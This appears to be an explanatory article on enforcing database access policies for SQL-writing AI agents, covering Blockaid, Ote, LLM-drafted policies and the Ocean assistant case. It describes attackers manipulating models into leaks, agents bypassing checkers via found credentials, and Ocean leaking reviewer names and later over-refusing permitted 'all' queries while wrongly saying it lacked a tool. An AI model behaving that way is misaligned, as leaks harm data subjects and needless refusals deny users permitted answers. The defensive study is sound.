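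Even where a checker enforces the policy, the agent works better if its prompt describes the policy too. Fei and colleagues imagine a sales analyst who asks which departments have the highest average revenue per employee. The analyst may read the sales table but not which department an employee belongs to. If the prompt omits this rule, the model writes the obvious query and the database rejects it. The data are safe, but the analyst gets neither an answer nor an explanation. With the rule in its prompt, the model can explain that department figures are restricted and offer something the analyst may see.

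For Ana's agent, the prompt could include the definitions of V1, V2 and V3 and a note that a checker will refuse anything else. This would avoid many refusals, each of which can occupy Blockaid's solvers for several seconds. It also costs little, since adding the role and its permissions raised the cost of a GPT-5 query by less than 2 percent in the tests by Fei and colleagues. The prompt must not contain anything Ana isn't allowed to know, because she may be able to get the model to repeat it.

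### Will better models close the gap?

The models in these experiments are about a year old or older, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. The two DeepSeek variants had violation rates of 2.1 and 33.6 percent on Spider, which suggests how much a better way of answering can help. It would be unwise to argue for a checker by assuming that models will always be bad at following access rules.

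But a low error rate in a test doesn't prove that a model will always follow the rules. On Spider, Miyamoto and colleagues measured no violations for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen with retries, the same result as for constrained decoding. The same model with retries broke the rules once in 1,534 requests on BIRD, and about 45 times in 19,624 on a version of Spider with the roles from *Role-Conditioned Refusals*. Constrained decoding had no violations on any of the three, because its result follows from how the software works and doesn't depend on the test questions.

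A model that makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen requests could still have an error rate of up to about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At 100,000 requests a year, that rate would mean about 300 leaks. Larger tests without mistakes would lower this limit, but the results apply only to requests like those tested.

An attacker chooses requests deliberately and can try many of them. Suppose a manipulation works once in 1,000 attempts and the attempts are independent. A program that tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. A wording that works may work again on every other copy of the same model. A sound checker rejects every forbidden query, however the request is worded and however many times the attacker tries.

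A checker's code can also contain mistakes, and Blockaid's prototype omits two steps that its proof requires. Developers can find such gaps by comparing the code with the design, and a fix applies to every later query. A model's mistake on one request is harder to trace to a cause, and retraining the model may change its behaviour on other requests.

The difference matters little if the data are not sensitive, if the user could obtain them anyway, or if only a few trusted colleagues use the agent. A well-tested prompt rule may then be enough, and defining views could be more trouble than an occasional mistake. The difference matters much more if outsiders can add text that the agent will read, if thousands of people with different rights share the agent, or if a single disclosure can't be undone, as with medical records. An organization may also have to show an auditor why one student can't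 read another's grades, and a test score can't show that for untested requests.

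## Who writes the views, and where must the check sit?

A sound checker enforces the authorized views exactly as the administrator wrote them, including any mistakes. If the administrator left out the last line of V2, `WHERE me.student = $user`, the view would return every registration at the university. The checker would then let Ana's agent find out that Ben takes OS, having correctly proved that the views permit the query.

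Such mistakes are easy to make. When Zhang and colleagues wrote views for the three web applications they tested Blockaid on, one of them spent about a month on the policy for the online shop Spree. They found it straightforward to turn a known rule into SQL but hard to work out the intended rules, which they did by reading source code and trying the programs on sample data. Some rules also had odd exceptions. For example, Spree hides items at inactive locations except when it searches for products that customers can backorder.

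One mistake in these handwritten views was the missing join condition that gave any instructor access to every course's assignments. Writing the policy also revealed two bugs in the course-management program Autolab itself. Autolab showed some announcements outside their intended dates, and let students download an unreleased handout from one page although another page hid it.

### Extracting views from an existing program

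An organization that wants an agent often already has a web application for the same data, with access rules embedded in its code. Zhang, Bali and colleagues (2026) present Ote, a tool that turns those rules into views, in *Extracting Database Access-Control Policies From Web Applications*. Three of them also worked on Blockaid.

Suppose the university's website has a page that shows the grades for a course. The program looks up the user's role in the course, stops with an error if the user isn't an instructor, and otherwise fetches the grades. Ote would process this page as follows:

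1. It runs the code on a small invented database. Each input has an ordinary value and a symbol, such as "the user" or "the requested course", so Ote can describe what happens in general terms.
2. It records every query, and every condition on which the program branches. Here the grades query runs only after the role query has returned a row marked as an instructor.
3. It reverses one of the conditions, has an SMT solver find inputs that fit, and runs the code again. It repeats this until it has covered all the paths it can find within its limits.
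4. It merges the records. If a query runs whether or not a condition holds, Ote drops the condition.
5. It turns each query and its remaining conditions into a view. The user's identity stays as a parameter, but the requested course disappears, because a user can request any course.
6. It uses Blockaid to find and delete views that reveal nothing beyond the others.

The page would produce essentially this view:

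```sql
SELECT Grades.*
FROM Roles
JOIN Grades ON Grades.course = Roles.course
WHERE Roles.person = $user
AND Roles.is_instructor
```

Zhang and colleagues tried Ote on six kinds of page in each of three applications: the social network diaspora, Autolab, and The Odin Project, a site that teaches web development. On a large cloud server, Ote produced 134 views for diaspora in 4.7 hours, 144 for Autolab in 3.9 hours, and 24 for The Odin Project in 59 minutes.

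Many conditions affect only how a page looks, such as whether it prints "Unofficial" beside a submission, but each one can double the number of paths Ote must analyze. To save time, Ote uses a coding agent based on GPT-5 to identify conditions that don't affect data access, and ignores them. Without this step, Ote hadn't finished analyzing the five largest pages after ten hours. The agent classified more than 600 conditions as irrelevant. The researchers checked each classification by hand and found them all correct, after adding seven hints to the programs' code. This review matters for security because one wrong classification could remove an access check from a view.

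Comparing the extracted views with the handwritten ones showed that the handwritten views allowed too much access in some places and too little in others. The handwritten Autolab policy let course assistants read five types of record in disabled courses, which the program shows only to instructors. It also did not give instructors access to all the attachments in their courses. The handwritten diaspora policy omitted data that some notifications need.

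The extracted views also exposed a bug in the code. None of the views for submissions tested whether an assignment was an exam, although Autolab is supposed to stop students from downloading their earlier exam submissions. Years before, the researchers had accidentally disabled this test by giving a software library the wrong column name. Ote reproduced the faulty behaviour, and a person had to notice the missing condition. The researchers warn that reviewers may accept a plausible policy too readily because a tool produced it.

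A reviewer can shorten the list of views by adding broader ones. In diaspora, 39 views revealed user profiles under various conditions, although most profile data is meant to be public. The researchers added four simpler views, and Ote then removed 36 of the 39 as redundant.

Ote doesn't guarantee that it finds every query or condition. It tests databases with at most two rows per table, supports only programs written with the web framework Ruby on Rails, and can't express a rule that depends on the absence of a row. It also replaces a count with the identifiers of the counted rows. A page that shows only how many students take a course could therefore produce a view that reveals who they are. For an aggregate like V3, the administrator still has to write the view by hand.

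### Drafting and testing a policy

A language model could write the first draft instead, but a draft can be valid code and still be wrong. In *Reparo* (2026), models wrote access policies from the contents of software projects, and 99 to 100 percent of the policies passed a validator after automatic repair. The validator checks whether a policy follows the rules of its language, not whether it gives access to the right people. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model given one attempt left out the ownership condition in 60 percent of the policies that needed one. A typical error of this kind gives access to any nurse instead of only the assigned nurse. At the university, the same mistake would let students see other students' grades.

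Both studies used special policy languages, but SQL views carry the same risk. *PIMENTO* (2026) uses a model to translate privacy rules into SQL views and proves that the views permit exactly what the rules permit, but the proof assumes that the model translated the rules faithfully. In *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, Xiaofei Zhang (2026) points out that if a model proposes a policy, one must trust the model again, unless the system automatically accepts only changes that narrow access.

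Whoever writes the views, the administrator can test them against a list of secrets. Zhang, Panda and Shenker (2023), in *Access Control for Database Applications*, suggest using a criterion from logic called positive query implication. The administrator checks whether any possible contents of the views would make some answer to a secret query certain. Some contents would do so for "what is Dee's grade in AI?", because the course might have only two students. Unlike a determinacy test, this test would have flagged V3.

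The criterion is strict: V3 would still fail it if the view covered only courses with more than ten grades, because a perfect average reveals every grade. The administrator then has to decide whether that case matters. Zhang and colleagues knew only of theoretical algorithms for this test, and only for conjunctive queries, so for now an administrator would probably have to check a view like V3 by hand.

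### Does an application's policy suit an agent?

Even a perfect copy of an application's policy may give an agent too much access. A web page displays a fixed selection of data, but a policy extracted from its queries covers everything the program fetches, including columns the page never displays. Zhang and colleagues worked with versions of diaspora and Autolab that they had already changed to fetch sensitive data only when it affects the output. Without such changes, an agent could read a tutor's private comment because the program fetched the whole row to print a grade.

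Dropping the requested value from a view can also expose private data. Suppose students can share a transcript through a link containing a long random code, which the page uses to fetch the transcript and which strangers can't guess. An extracted view would drop the code, just as it dropped the requested course, so an agent could list every shared transcript with one query. A reviewer has to find such views and remove them, so that shared transcripts are available only through the website.

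Agents also make it easier to combine data. A lecturer can look up the same student on five course pages, but rarely will. An agent can join the five sets of grades in one query and rank all the students whose results are getting worse. The lecturer was entitled to see each grade, but the university may never have decided whether lecturers should have such a ranking.

An extracted policy is therefore a good first draft, but the agent should usually get less access than it grants. The administrator can delete views the agent doesn't need without weakening the guarantee, because removing a view never permits additional queries.

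### What the checker has to rely on

The right views don't help if the checker applies them to the wrong person. That could happen if the agent's database tool let the model fill in the user's name along with the query. The surrounding software must take the name from Ana's login and attach it where the model can't change it.

Oracle's database receives the user's identity in a signed token. According to Oracle's *End-User Security Context*, the application must also present its own token, and the database rejects any token that has expired, typically after about an hour, or that was meant for another database.

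Every route to the data must also pass through the checker. Applications often keep copies of query results in a cache, and some store sensitive data in files. Blockaid can check a read from a cache if a developer has recorded which queries produce the cached value. Zhang and colleagues gave each file a random name and protected the column that holds the names. An agent that could list the directory would defeat this method.

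The agent must hold no other database credentials. This is harder to ensure if the agent can run code, because a program might find a password in a configuration file and open its own connection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend running an SQL agent's Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that allows only the necessary connections. The password for the checker's account needs particular care, since that account must be able to read whole tables to answer queries such as Ana's average.

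Developers can put the check in one of three places:

| Place | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| In the database | Covers every client and can also control how a query runs | The database's maker has to build it |
| In a proxy, a separate program between agent and database | Works with an unmodified database and keeps the password away from the agent | The network must block direct connections, and the proxy must learn who the user is |
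| In the agent's query tool | Easy to add, and the application already knows who is logged in | Other tools and code can bypass it |

Blockaid's design allows the check to sit in different places, though the prototype runs inside the web server as a driver. For an agent that runs its own code, a separate proxy is safer. If the agent has only a few fixed tools and can't run code, a check inside the query tool may be enough.

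A check in the database can still leave too much to the application. Oracle describes a marketing manager who may see a product's total sales but not individual orders. The application briefly activates an extra role that can read the order lines, runs a summary query, and deactivates the role. This is reasonable if a programmer wrote the summary query, but if a model writes it, the role's permissions would also let the query return individual order lines. A view that contains only the totals would prevent this.

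### Peer-review scores from a read-only assistant

Evil Martians, a software consultancy, found a gap of this kind in its own internal Rails application, where an assistant called Ocean answers staff questions by writing SQL. Ocean could run any single `SELECT` but no command that changes data. That seemed sufficient while everyone at the company could see most of the data. Then the company added peer reviews to the application, and the chief executive asked whether Ocean could reveal them.

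The developers tested it on demonstration data with a plain request for active reviews and their scores. Ocean returned the scores and the written feedback, along with the reviewers' names, which they had not requested. The application's access rules were working, but they were written in Ruby, and Ocean's SQL bypassed them by going straight to the database.

The developers considered removing SQL, but Ocean would then have been unable to answer questions they hadn't anticipated. They rejected database views because these would duplicate the rules in the Ruby code. Their database, SQLite, has no row-level security, and they didn't want privacy to depend on a query rewriter of their own.

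Instead, they added a declaration to the Ruby policy for each table, which states the rows and columns that Ocean may show the current user. A table without a declaration is off limits. Ocean now has two ways to query data:

- **Raw SQL** works only if every table in the query is fully open. A parser lists the tables, and the tool rejects the query if any of them has restricted rows or columns.
- **A restricted tool** reads one table at a time. Ocean can choose columns, exact-match filters, an order and a limit, and the tool applies the Ruby rules.

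When the developers repeated the test, Ocean returned only permitted details of two reviews and explained what it couldn't show. They also wrote 14 tests that run the real model. One puts a secret value in a table, and ordinary code, rather than a model, fails the test if that value appears in the answer.

This gate is much simpler than a validity check. It resembles Blockaid's shortcut of accepting queries that use only columns visible for every row. The gate needs no solver, and it allows `GROUP BY` on open tables, which Blockaid's prototype doesn't support. But it depends on the parser finding every table. Ocean's parser follows PostgreSQL's grammar while the data is in SQLite, so the developers allow only SQL they have tested in both.

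The gate also refuses many queries that a validity check would allow. At the university, both Grades and Registered contain restricted rows, so Ana's agent couldn't use raw SQL on either. It could fetch her own grades through the restricted tool, but that tool can't compute a course average, even though V3 permits it. Questions that mix open and restricted data also take more steps. In one example, Ocean needed six tool calls, carrying identifiers from one result to the next query, to find projects that an employee shared with a colleague due for review.

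For a company where most tables are open, this is probably a better choice than writing and proving a full set of views. An organization can also use both methods, with the gate passing queries on open tables and a validity checker examining the rest.

### Helping the agent ask a narrower question

When the gate rejects a query, it returns an error message that includes the name of the restricted table and an instruction for Ocean to use the other tool. A rejection is harder to explain with a validity checker, because its views list only what is permitted, so the message can't cite a single rule that forbids the query.

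The checker could return its counterexample, a pair of invented databases. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a developer would know what to do with it. A language model might make better use of it, but the invented grades would then be in its context, and it could report one of them to Ana as Ben's real grade.

They suggest offering a repair instead. They had developers in mind, but two of their proposals also suit agents. The first is to narrow the query. If Ana's agent asks for all grades in databases, the checker can suggest adding `student = 'Ana'`. Formally, the checker looks for a query over the views that always returns a subset of the original answer, ideally the largest possible. The second is to find a missing fact, such as Ana's registration in AI, that would make the query permissible once the agent has established it. The fact must be consistent with the earlier answers in the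 session.

The agent has to choose the narrower query itself and tell Ana that the question has changed. If the checker ran that query automatically, it would silently filter the results. Narrowing also works poorly for aggregates, because the average of Ana's own grades is not a part of the class average. For those queries, the checker could instead list the permitted averages that use the same table.

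Such a message reveals part of the policy. Zhang and colleagues treat the policy and table definitions as public, so this is harmless under their assumptions. But if an administrator names particular people in a view, such as students under investigation, the policy contains a secret that a helpful refusal could disclose.

No published experiment seems to measure how often models repair SQL that a validity checker has refused, but related results suggest that specific messages help. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-SQLFix*, studied queries that failed because of errors such as a wrong column name. Their analyser identifies the exact SQL rule that a query breaks. With this feedback, models fixed 77.8 percent of the errors they had left unfixed when given only the database's error messages, and needed less than half as many attempts. Queries with such errors can usually be corrected,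 but a forbidden question may have no permitted version.

Experiments with refused tool calls are less encouraging. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested 70 cases in which an attack led to forbidden calls. When the agent received only a generic denial, it completed the user's task in 32.5 percent of the cases with a denial and was denied at least once more in 70 percent. Explaining which condition had failed improved recovery, but in the *LEANGUARD* experiments, agents recovered from fewer than 10 percent of denied actions even with explanations. Many of those actions may have been impossible to permit, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the models misunderstood the messages.

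An agent can also become too cautious. After the developers restricted Ocean, it sometimes refused to answer questions containing words such as "all" or "everyone", because it treated these questions as attempts to get around the rules. When asked for all current reviews in the company, it replied that it had no tool for this. The developers kept the access rules the same but changed the prompt to explain that "all" means everything the user may see, and Ocean then ran the permitted query.

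If permitted questions keep failing, the administrator may need to add a view. Zhang and colleagues warn that frustrated administrators may stop the refusals by making the policy too broad. A model can collect the refused queries and draft a narrow view that would allow them, but a person should approve it because the checker will enforce that view for every later query.
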